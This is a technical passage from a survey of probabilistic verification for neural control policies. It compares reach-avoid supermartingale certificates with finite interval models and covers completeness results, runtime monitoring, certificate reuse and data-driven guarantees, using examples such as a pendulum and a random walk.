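The formula is more useful for showing what makes a system hard. Halving the noise doubles L, since a given shift then changes the landing probabilities twice as much. A system with little noise therefore needs smaller cells than a noisy one, although it is usually easier to control. If the noise takes only a few separate values, as with the robot that moves exactly 0.01 forward or back, no finite L exists. The interval model for that robot fails until the cells are as narrow as its step.

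### Without a deadline, the objection to certificates disappears

A RASM must fall on average, so it has no allowance β that accumulates over a horizon H. That accumulation caused the gap in the particle example, so this cause doesn't apply to a RASM. The remaining question is whether a RASM exists for thresholds close to the true probability.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Bai Xue, 2024) studies this question for closely related conditions, beginning with avoidance over unlimited time. In that case, the exact failure probability is itself a valid barrier function, so a certificate exists whenever the system meets the threshold, even if it only just does.

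Reach-avoid properties are harder, because the recursion can have several solutions. Consider a function s that should lie below the probability of success. It is natural to require that s is at most 1 on the target, at most 0 on the unsafe set, and no larger than its own expected next value everywhere else. If the system can hover forever in some region, these conditions allow s to be 1 throughout that region, which would be a false proof of success. Xue gives two remedies. If the system leaves the undecided region with probability 1, the false solutions disappear and the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Otherwise, one can require

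s(x) ≤ γ·E[s(f(x, π(x), w))]

for some γ below 1. In a region where the system hovers forever, s would have to be at most γ times its own largest value, so it can't be positive there. Such a function exists for every threshold strictly below the true probability. It is the average of γ^t over all runs, where t is the time of success, the same quantity that the walk's value function proved as a threshold.

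That theorem covers a single initial state. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, August 2026) extended it to closed, bounded sets of initial states. But the extended theorem's certificate may be discontinuous, so it is a poor match for neural networks, whose outputs change continuously.

*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) removed this obstacle a month later. The proof approximates the discontinuous function from below by continuous ones, which can be inaccurate only on a set of very small volume around the jumps. The theorem therefore assumes that, from every undecided state, the probability of landing in a set becomes small as the set's volume does. Noise with a bounded density that pushes the state in every direction satisfies this assumption.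 The pendulum satisfies it wherever its velocity limit doesn't interfere, but the robot with steps of exactly 0.01 doesn't.

### From Xue's function to a RASM

Xue's conditions are not those of a RASM, but a short calculation connects them. After shifting and rescaling, the theorem gives a continuous function s that satisfies the inequality with γ, is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on the unsafe set, and is at least q on the initial states. Here q can be any number that the true reach-avoid probability exceeds from every initial state. The function s can't be above 1 anywhere, because outside the target it is at most γ times the largest value of s. Now let

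V(x) = (1 − s(x))/(1 − q).

V is nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1−q) on the unsafe ones. Outside the target, V falls on average by at least s(x)·(1/γ − 1)/(1 − q). This amount could become arbitrarily small where s is close to zero, but for a threshold p slightly below q, the decrease condition applies only where V is below 1/(1−p). In those states, s is above (q − p)/(1 − p), so the average decrease is at least a fixed ε > 0.

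Under Xue's assumptions, a continuous RASM exists for every threshold strictly below the true probability. All its conditions can hold with a margin, and a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as we like, so a neural RASM also exists.

Finite models can also come arbitrarily close to the true reach-avoid probability without a deadline, if L is finite. The probability of success within H steps approaches the probability without a deadline as H grows, so we can choose H large enough to make the difference negligible, and then make the cells small enough for that H. The contrast that Laurenti and Lahijanian found therefore applies to barrier functions with a deadline, but not to RASMs.

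Both methods need a finer grid to get closer to the true probability. Let r be the true failure probability from the worst initial state, and let N be the average number of steps before a run from there reaches the target or the level. V starts at 1 or less, and its average falls by at least ε·N by the end of the run. Runs that fail contribute at least r/(1−p) to the final average, so ε is at most (1 − r/(1−p))/N. If r is 2.5% and N is 10, a threshold of 95% allows an ε of up to 0.05, but a threshold of 97.4% allows only about 0.004. The margin of the uniform grid check has to fit within ε, so raising the threshold from 95% to 97.4% requires a grid about 13 times finer. In a finite model, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the cell size.

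### Certificates for tasks that never end

For tasks such as returning to a charging station infinitely often, a policy may meet the specification and still have no certificate of the existing kinds. Henzinger and colleagues report this limitation in their own certificates and trace it to both the safety part and the recurrence part.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (May 2026) gave the first numerical certificates with a completeness proof for all omega-regular properties. The proof covers systems with countably many states, such as a program with integer variables. If the property holds with probability 1, a certificate exists. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates exist for bounds arbitrarily close to that probability.

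Such properties are difficult because a run can satisfy them in different ways. If a run must not visit A infinitely often without also visiting B infinitely often, it can either keep visiting B or stop visiting A. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues therefore add an absorbing region J outside A. From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. Each time a run enters J, it has another chance of never returning to A, so a run that keeps entering J eventually stops visiting A with probability 1. It remains to prove that runs reach B or J with probability 1 unless they leave a larger region I. A barrier function bounds the probability of leaving I.

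One example is a casino that lends money. A gambler bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin while solvent, and on a coin biased against the gambler while in debt. The claim is that the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. If the biased coin wins 45% of the time, a gambler who owes one dollar becomes solvent again with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. This is below 1, so debt is an absorbing region. A solvent gambler falls into debt with probability 1, but the average time until then is infinite, so a ranking supermartingale can't prove that this happens. The new certificate uses a weaker condition, which the gambler's wealth plus one satisfies because it doesn't rise on average and falls by a dollar with probability one half at each step.

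The pendulum's states form a continuum, so this completeness theorem doesn't cover it. The decomposition into regions and the rule for bounding the probability of leaving I are complete for continuous systems too, but a complete rule for proving that a continuous system reaches a region with probability 1 is still missing. In 2025, Abate described such necessity results as a newer and less explored area than the search for sufficient conditions.

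### What a failed search means

If no RASM exists for a threshold, then under Xue's assumptions the true probability from some initial state is no higher than that threshold. But training can't establish that no RASM exists. It tries a sequence of networks of one size, and stops when the time runs out. There are at least four reasons why it may fail:

- The policy may really miss the threshold.
- A certificate may exist that a network of the chosen size can't represent.
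- Gradient descent may not find a certificate that the network could represent.
- The learner may find a valid certificate that the verifier can't confirm with the available grid.

In the pendulum experiments of Badings and colleagues, the baseline failed to certify bounds above 80%, while the full method certified 99.9999%. Failure to certify a bound can therefore be weak evidence that the true probability is lower. The learner also adjusts the policy, so the two versions probably ended with different policies, but both started from the same kind of pre-training.

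For systems described by polynomials, convex optimisation can search for a polynomial certificate of a given degree. Xue's 2026 paper proves that this search eventually succeeds as the degrees increase, if the true probability exceeds the threshold from every initial state. There is no such theorem for gradient descent. However, a failed polynomial search is never conclusive, because the next degree might succeed. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a typical neural policy, which isn't a polynomial.

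To show that a policy misses its threshold, we need an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability. A finite model gives this bound along with the lower bound, and a certificate can give it too. If a function is nonnegative everywhere, at least 1 on the target, and doesn't rise on average at undecided states, then by Ville's inequality its value at any state is at least the reach-avoid probability from there. A value below p at a single initial state therefore proves that the policy violates the specification. Xue's 2024 paper shows that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, because the exact reach-avoid probability satisfies them. Every policy that violates the specification therefore has such a certificate, although a neural network may be unable to represent it or training may fail to find it. Running this search alongside the search for a RASM would let the method return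 "no" as well as "yes" and "unknown".

The same upper bounds help show how loose a proved lower bound is. If the upper bound is only slightly higher, the lower bound can't be improved much. A large gap is less informative, since either bound could be the loose one.

Simulation can help show whether a certificate's bound is loose. Suppose a RASM gives a lower bound of 92% on the reach-avoid probability from some state x, and 10,000 simulated runs from x all succeed. The true probability from x is then above 99.9% with high confidence, so the bound is loose at x. The comparison has to use the certificate's bound for that same state, 1 − (1−p)·V(x). Comparing the average success rate over random initial states with the threshold p would be misleading, because p has to hold from the worst initial state.

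### What each method stores and recomputes

Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that finite models are more accurate but barrier functions take less computation, because a barrier needs a single optimisation while a finite model needs one small linear program per cell and time step. They add that this count isn't the same as running time, which matters for neural certificates because they also need a grid for the final check. For both finite models and neural certificates, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Polynomial certificates have no grid, but their number of coefficients grows quickly. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in two variables, 3,003 in six and 12,870 in eight.

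The interval model's grid takes more memory than the verifier's. For the pendulum with cells of side 0.01, the interval model has 19,600 cells. Each can lead to up to 50 others, and each transition has two probability bounds, so the model stores up to about 2 million numbers. A certificate network with three hidden layers of 128 units has about 33,500 weights. The verifier can check one grid point and discard it before moving to the next, so a finer grid takes more time but hardly any more memory.

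In an interval model with two state variables, halving the side of each cell gives four times as many cells. Once the cells are small compared with the noise, each cell also leads to about four times as many others, so the number of transitions grows by a factor of about 16. With four state variables and independent noise in each, the factor is about 256, while the number of grid points for a certificate grows by a factor of 16. Abate describes the resulting choice between algorithms that take a long time to build a small finite model and algorithms that quickly build a large one that takes a lot of computation to analyse.

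In return, a finite model can be reused. The same transition bounds work for every threshold, and value iteration finds the best threshold that can be proved from the model. The bounds also work for a different target or unsafe set if its edges line up with cell boundaries. A certificate is valid for one target and one unsafe set, so changing either usually means training again. If the policy changes, both methods have to repeat most of their work. The learner–verifier loop repeats it after every round that adjusts the policy.

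The size of the policy network is the main obstacle for an SMT solver, but not for a certificate's grid check or a finite model. In the grid check, a larger network slows down each evaluation and may require a finer grid. For a finite model, a program bounds the policy's actions once in every cell, and the network's size doesn't affect how long value iteration takes afterwards. A large network can still make the result worse, because loose bounds on the actions widen the probability intervals.

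### Barriers on a grid, measured against networks and polynomials

*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison on common systems. Its method combines the two approaches. It divides the safe set into cells, bounds the transition probabilities as for an interval MDP, and then looks for a barrier function that is constant on each cell. The expected next value is then a weighted sum of the cell values, so finding the best function is a convex problem and doesn't require training a network.

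Three algorithms solve this problem. The first turns it into one large linear program, which gives the exact optimum but becomes slow with many cells. The second repeatedly solves two smaller linear programs and adds the worst transition probabilities it finds as counterexamples. It also reaches the optimum but can use a lot of memory. The third uses gradient descent, which handles the most cells but may stop too early.

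In every task, the system must avoid the unsafe set for 10 steps. The table shows selected results. Times for the piecewise barriers include computing the transition bounds.

| System | State variables | Piecewise constant barrier | Neural barrier | Polynomial barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no obstacles | 2 | 99.2% in 0.06 s (64 cells) | 97.6% in 68 min | 99.2% in 8 min |
| Linear, two obstacles | 2 | 92.7% in 69 s (2,926 cells) | 92.8% in 60 min | 7.5% in 3 min |
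| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 100% after rounding, in 7 s (120 cells) | 99.9% in 71 min | 99.9% in 8 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 99.8% in 34 min (2,400 cells) | not run | 0% in 91 min |
| Quadrotor, no obstacles | 6 | 91.2% in 2.8 h (46,656 cells) | not run | 90.0% in 2.4 h |
| Quadrotor with obstacles | 6 | 90.0% in 2.9 h (46,656 cells) | not run | 0% in 2.4 h |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 56.0% in 11.6 h (128,000 cells) | not run | 0% in 4.1 h |

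The polynomials fail mainly where there are obstacles inside the safe set. A smooth polynomial cannot easily rise to 1 at a small obstacle and fall again right next to it, and in the two-dimensional example it stays near 1 almost everywhere. The neural barriers work much better with obstacles. On the system with two obstacles, the neural barrier proved a probability of 79.2% with only 900 cells, compared with 49.4% for the piecewise barrier.

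Mazouz and colleagues trained every neural barrier for 150 epochs of 400 iterations, so even the easiest system took about an hour. Stopping as soon as the certificate was good enough might have been much faster, so these times may overstate how long the method needs. Their program also couldn't handle the larger systems, either because it used too much memory or because the systems' controllers switch between modes.

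The results in six and eight dimensions use very coarse grids. The 46,656 cells in six dimensions correspond to six divisions per variable, and the 128,000 cells in eight dimensions correspond to between four and five on average. Five divisions for all eight variables would require 390,625 cells. The unicycle task is also short. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so the 99.8% bound covers a tenth of a second of driving.

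Mazouz and colleagues' main results table omits the most obvious alternative, value iteration on the same cells and transition bounds, but we can compare the two in theory. Suppose a piecewise barrier has the value bᵢ in cell i and rises on average by at most β per step under the worst transition probabilities. By the same induction as before, the failure bound from value iteration after k rounds is at most bᵢ + k·β in cell i, so value iteration never gives a weaker bound on the same grid. Ten rounds also take about as much work as ten steps of gradient descent, and the program here needs at least 50 steps before it can stop. The piecewise barrier takes less computation only if the horizon H is long, since the size of its optimisation problem doesn't depend on the number of time steps, but then β·H also becomes large.

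### No direct test of RASMs against finite models

None of the studies discussed here runs a RASM and a finite model on the same system with the same policy. The comparisons by Laurenti and Lahijanian and by Mazouz and colleagues concern avoidance with a deadline, where the barrier condition has the weakness described above. Cao and colleagues compare conditions for unlimited time, but only for different kinds of certificates, not finite models. The pendulum is the nearest thing to a shared test, but the many papers that use it choose different motors, noise, targets and policies. We therefore can't judge which method is better by comparing a proved 99.9999% for one pendulum with 90.8% for another.

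A useful experiment would fix one trained policy, run both methods on the same equations, and report the proved lower bound, the finite model's upper bound, time and memory. If the policy were not fixed, the learner could change it to make the system easier to verify, while the finite model would still be used to verify the original.

The two-dimensional tasks on which logRASMs reached 99.9999% would be a good place to start. Their noise is bounded, and a good policy may reach the target from every initial state regardless of the noise. If the cells are small enough that the interval model contains no path to the unsafe set, and the worst-case choice can't put off reaching the target forever, value iteration returns a lower bound of exactly 100%, which no RASM or logRASM can prove. A grid with cells of side 0.01 would require 2 million numbers, so the computation would fit easily on a laptop,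 though the cells might have to be smaller.

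## What happens to the guarantee when the system differs from its model

RASMs and finite models both provide guarantees about a mathematical model of the system. These guarantees assume that the function f correctly gives the next state, that the noise has the specified distribution, that the policy receives the exact state, and that the policy network hasn't changed since it was verified. A worn motor can violate the first assumption, gustier weather the second, an inaccurate sensor the third, and a software update the fourth.

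Such errors can easily exceed the noise in the model. The trained pendulum policy has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.47, so a sensor error of 0.01 in the angle can change its action by up to 0.0047. The motor multiplies this by 8, so the next velocity can be off by up to 0.038. The modelled noise can change the velocity by at most 0.02.

### A small shift in the noise

In the five-state walk, the certificate 2.9^(x−1) proves a reach-avoid probability of 95.9% if each step goes up with probability 0.25. If the real probability of an upward step is 0.26, the certificate's expected next value is 0.74/2.9 + 0.26·2.9 = 1.009 times its current value. The function then rises on average at every position between the ends, so it is no longer a RASM.

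The certificate still gives a weaker bound with a deadline. Its average rise is largest at position 3, at 0.077 per step. By the same reasoning as for barrier functions with a deadline, the probability of hitting position 4 within N steps is at most (1 + 0.077·N)/24.4. This bound is 7% for 10 steps and 36% for 100, and it becomes useless after about 300 steps, when it reaches 100%. It also doesn't guarantee anything about reaching the target.

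The walk has hardly changed and still succeeds with probability 97.1%. This is above the 95.9% threshold, but the proof that the walk meets the threshold no longer holds.

| Certificate | Threshold proved | Valid while the probability of a step up is below | True success probability at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 2^(x−1) | 87.5% | 33.3% | 93.3% |
| 2.9^(x−1) | 95.9% | 25.6% | 97.3% |
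| (3^x − 1)/2 + 0.01·T(x), divided by 1.018 | 97.455% | 25.03% | 97.49% |

A tighter bound remains valid only for smaller model errors. This is unavoidable, because a certificate that is valid for a range of walks can only prove a threshold that the worst walk in the range also meets.

### Betting against the certificate

One response is to keep checking the system while it runs. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, update the probability bound as observations come in, assuming that an observation reveals only that the state lies in some set. They divide an upper bound on the probability of both failing and producing the observations by a lower bound on the probability of the observations. If the walk is at position 2 after its first step, for instance, the failure probability rises from 2.5%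 to 2.5%/25% = 10%. But this calculation still relies on the model and its noise distribution.

Giacobbe and colleagues test a consequence of the model, the expected decrease condition, with a program that monitors a single run and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the condition fails. The certificate V may rise by chance even when the condition holds, so the program has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

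A program can test the certificate's condition on the running system by placing imaginary bets. It starts with one unit of money and, before each step, stakes some fraction of its wealth on the certificate function V falling by less than required. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising an alarm is then at most 5%, however long the program watches and however it chooses its stakes.

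The running example is the robot from the first section, whose distance from the target must fall by 0.005 per step on average. Suppose the model omits a hill between distances 7 and 3 that is steepest at 5. The slip probability at distance x rises from ¼ to ¼ + a·b(x), where b(x) increases from 0 at the edges of the hill to 1 at distance 5. The expected change in distance becomes −0.005 + 0.02·a·b(x), so any positive a violates the condition.

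The program scores each slip +¾ and each forward step −¼, which averages zero on flat ground. With a stake of 0.2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.95. The bet is fair on flat ground because the average factor there is ¾·0.95 + ¼·1.15 = 1. If a is 0.25, the robot slips half the time at the steepest point, and the wealth typically grows by 4.5% per step there. It would reach 20 after about 70 such steps. If a is 0.0625, it would need about 360 steps at the steepest point to reach 20.

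The real monitor has no advance information about the hill, so it must set its stakes from earlier scores. It can weight all the scores equally or give more weight to those that are recent or from nearby states. It also divides its money among several strategies and keeps some in reserve, so that losses on flat ground don't leave it with nothing to bet when the robot reaches the hill. In the tests, monitors that used a single range for "recent" or "nearby" needed a median of 441 to 670 observations after the robot entered the hill.

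Giacobbe and colleagues also tested the method on a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a moving mass under linear feedback control. They made 50 runs per setting, each with up to 32,768 observations. For these systems they could calculate exactly where the condition fails.

| Change to the system | Share of observations where the condition fails | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, recent scores | Alarms, nearby states |
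|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Moving mass, 5% weaker feedback | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Moving mass, 20% weaker feedback | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the building, V decreases by more than required at most temperatures, which hides the violations at other temperatures. Only the monitor that compares nearby states detects them.

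Giacobbe and colleagues also monitored 16 pairs of neural policies and certificates from the work on logRASMs, with added disturbances such as random pushes on the pendulum. When the test was only whether V rises on average, the monitor that uses nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. These figures are hard to interpret because the systems were slowed down to get longer runs, and nobody verified that the certificates are valid for the slower versions even without disturbances. Some alarms may therefore have nothing to do with the disturbances.

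### When there is no alarm

A run without an alarm doesn't show that the certificate is valid. With 5% weaker feedback, the moving mass violated the condition at every observation, yet every monitor missed it in more than half of the runs. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that a persistent violation eventually triggers an alarm with high probability, but their guarantee needs four times as many observations when the violation is half as large. The monitor also provides no information about states that the run never visits.

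Rare disasters are the worst case for this method. Suppose a RASM certifies a probability of 99.9999%, so V is at least one million in the unsafe set, but the motor jams once in 100,000 steps and throws the rod into that set. The jams add at least 10 to the expected next value of V. Since V is at most 1 at the start, the expected decrease condition fails there by a wide margin. The monitor cannot detect this until the first jam, when the rod has already fallen.

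An alarm doesn't mean the system will fail. When a is 0.0625, the robot still makes three quarters of its normal progress at the steepest point and reaches the target with probability 1. Giacobbe and colleagues leave open what a system should do after an alarm.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

Sometimes people know where the system has changed but not how, as when water spills on part of a warehouse floor. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) computes what an existing certificate still proves in that case. Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed region. The new threshold is the smaller of p and 1 − 1/m, and no threshold holds if m is below 1.

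The RASM proof already counts every run that reaches the level as a failure. Lowering the level to m puts the whole changed region at or above it, where the decrease condition doesn't apply. Outside that region, the one-step probabilities are unchanged, so the condition still holds. The new threshold is therefore correct whatever now happens on the wet floor.

If anything can happen at position 3 of the walk, the certificate 2.9^(x−1), which is 8.41 there, still proves a success probability of at least 88.1%. In the worst case, the walk never leaves position 3 once it gets there, and it succeeds with probability 92.3%. The tightest certificate in the table above is 12.80 at position 3 and proves at least 92.2%. It tolerated almost no change in the noise when the change applied at every position, but it proves the highest bound of the four when the change is confined to this one.

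For a neural certificate, the program only has to find a lower bound on V over the region, using interval bound propagation. Lutz and colleagues tested this on the three-by-three grid of rooms from the work on tasks with several stages. One policy had a certificate proving an 88% probability of getting from the middle room to the room on its right. After an arbitrary change in the bottom right room, the same certificate still proved 70%. The best route through all the stages had passed through the changed room, and the bound for that route fell to zero. Without any new training, the program then found another route with a success probability of at least 33%.

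They ran 63 combinations of task and changed room with five random seeds each. Training new certificates took 919 seconds on average, about a thousand times as long as their method, and the new certificates proved an average of only 51%. For whole routes, their method averaged 38%, compared with 42% for refining the old certificates and 20% for training new ones.

The method does badly if V is low in the changed region. Training doesn't require V to be high in rooms that the policy never visits, and only two of the nine original certificates were high in all of them. When the change was in a room next to the final target, the method gave an average bound of 24% for the route, compared with 40% from refining the old certificates. The method also can't help with a change that affects every state, such as a worn motor.

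The formula is stricter than necessary if the region overlaps the target. V is low there, but a RASM doesn't have to decrease inside the target, so those states can be left out when computing m.

### One certificate for a family of systems

Another option is to prove the bound in advance for every possible value of an uncertain quantity. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, treat an unknown parameter u, such as a failure rate, as an extra state variable that never changes. The certificate is then a function V(x, u), and the usual conditions must hold for every u in the given range. The existing theorems apply without a new proof.

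Their policies may also depend on the parameter u. A controller needs the value of u to use such a policy, but this problem doesn't arise for a fixed neural policy.

Their program finds polynomial certificates with an SMT solver. They tested it on variants of one random walk with one or two unknown parameters, to find the parameter values for which some policy reaches the target with probability at least 90%. With the better of two solvers, it determined the answer for at least 85% of the parameter range in under two and a half minutes. For one variant, it couldn't cover 87.5% of the range in 15 minutes. The program doesn't handle neural policies. A neural version would also need a grid over the parameters. At the constants used earlier, one unknown parameter would add a third variable to the pendulum's check and increase the number of grid points from millions to billions.

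Interval MDPs let each uncertain probability vary independently, from state to state and from one visit to the next. Suppose a drone has to pass two gates, and a steady wind of strength u helps at the first and hurts at the second. The drone passes them with probabilities 0.9 + u and 0.9 − u, where u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With one fixed u, the probability of passing both is 0.81 − u², which is at least 80%. An interval MDP combines the worst case at each gate and gives a lower bound of 0.8·0.8 = 64%. If the wind can turn between the gates, the probability can be as low as 64%, so the 80% bound no longer holds.

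Mallik and Žikelić note that parametric models are more expressive than interval models, because suitable parameters can represent intervals. A certificate can also cover an interval directly. In the walk, 2^(x−1) falls on average for every upward probability below one third, so its bound of 87.5% holds even if that probability changes at every step, for example within the range 0.2 to 0.3. Analysing the interval model gives a bound of 95.3% for the same range.

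### Certificates from data

If the noise distribution is unknown, it has to be estimated from samples, and the guarantee then involves two probabilities. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, if the procedure accepts a certificate, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε bounds the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe, and δ bounds the probability of drawing samples that lead the procedure to accept a false guarantee.

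The confidence level matters when the required reach-avoid probability is very high. If a lower bound of 99.9999% is proved with 95% confidence, there is up to a one in twenty chance that the samples led to a false bound. In that case, the true failure probability could be far above one in a million.

Samples alone can't easily show what happens over unlimited time, so Wu and colleagues first look for a region inside the safe set that the system can't leave, whatever value the noise takes. This step needs the range of the noise but not its distribution. They then use the samples only to bound the probability of reaching that region safely within a fixed number of steps. They prove that if no such region exists, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. The theorem requires a known function f and bounded noise with a known range, and their program uses polynomials.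 An earlier paper, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), covers safety up to a deadline and leaves reach-avoid properties and unknown dynamics to future work.

Without a model, the guarantee needs some further assumption. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies finite systems that can only be sampled. It shows that no fixed number of samples, chosen from only the system's size and the desired confidence, is enough to learn a ranking supermartingale or to check a given one. This is because the only step towards the target may have a tiny probability. If that probability is one in a million, it takes about three million samples to see the step with 95% confidence, and until the step appears, the system looks exactly like one that never reaches the target.

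The problem disappears if we know a lower bound on every nonzero probability. In that case, Akshay and colleagues estimate the model from samples and use the expected time to the target as the certificate. This time falls by exactly 1 per step in the estimated model, so it still falls in the real system if the estimates are close enough. In their experiments, the certificate often remained valid even when the estimates weren't close enough for the theorem to apply.

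A tighter certificate needs more samples. For the walk, 2^(x−1) is valid if the upward probability is within 8 percentage points of 0.25, which we can establish with 95% confidence from about 100 observed steps. The certificate for 97.455% allows an error of only 0.028 percentage points, which takes about nine million steps to establish.

### Updating, rechecking and making the proof robust

Lutz and colleagues present their method as a lightweight alternative to interval and parametric MDPs, where one must either know the possible changes in advance or update the model and solve it again. This update is arguably small, because only the transitions from the affected cells change, and value iteration then finds the worst case. For the walk with an unknown position 3, value iteration gives the exact 92.3%, which doesn't depend on the shape of any certificate. Reusing a certificate is still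 less work if nobody has built a finite model.

Finite models have a clearer advantage when the policy changes. After a small software update, the user only has to check that the new policy's actions in each cell still lie in the box computed for that cell, because the transition bounds hold for every policy that meets this condition. A supermartingale certificate must be verified again over the whole grid.

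An outside party can recheck a certificate without repeating the training. The checker needs the equations, the two networks and a verifier, which can be the checker's own program. For the pendulum, one pass takes around 20 seconds. Simple certificates can even be checked by hand. Mallik and Žikelić print a barrier function that is supposed to prove, for every policy, that a particle stays below 90 with probability at least 10%. The function increases with the particle's position. But if the policy always chooses the largest action, 0.6, the particle moves up by at least 0.1 per step on average, so the function rises where it must not. The claim is also false, since the true probability for that policy is below 1%. This is probably a slip in the printed example, but a reader can find it with one line of arithmetic.

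A finite model can also come with evidence that is easier to check than to find, such as the Farkas certificates that Akshay and colleagues mention for reachability. However, the outside party must also confirm that the finite model covers the continuous system, which means recomputing the transition bounds for every cell, and that is most of the original work. Neither recheck tests whether the equations describe the real machine. Runtime monitoring does, and it works with value iteration as well as neural certificates, because the failure bound from a converged value iteration also doesn't rise on average outside the target.

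Widening a finite model's intervals makes it robust but loosens its bounds. For a certificate, the verifier can instead check for a larger decrease than the grid requires. The pendulum's logRASM for 99.9999% has a Lipschitz bound of about 120. If the average of the velocity noise w₂ shifts by 0.1, the next state moves by at most 0.0021, and the left side of the decrease condition rises by at most 0.25. An extra decrease of 0.25 therefore covers this shift.

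Sensor errors are much harder to cover. An error of 0.01 can raise the left side by up to 4.7, while V has to rise by only 13.8 between the initial and the unsafe states. In a finite model with cells of side 0.01, the same error adds about eight cells to the range of possible next velocities. A policy that reacts less sharply to small changes in the state would reduce both effects.
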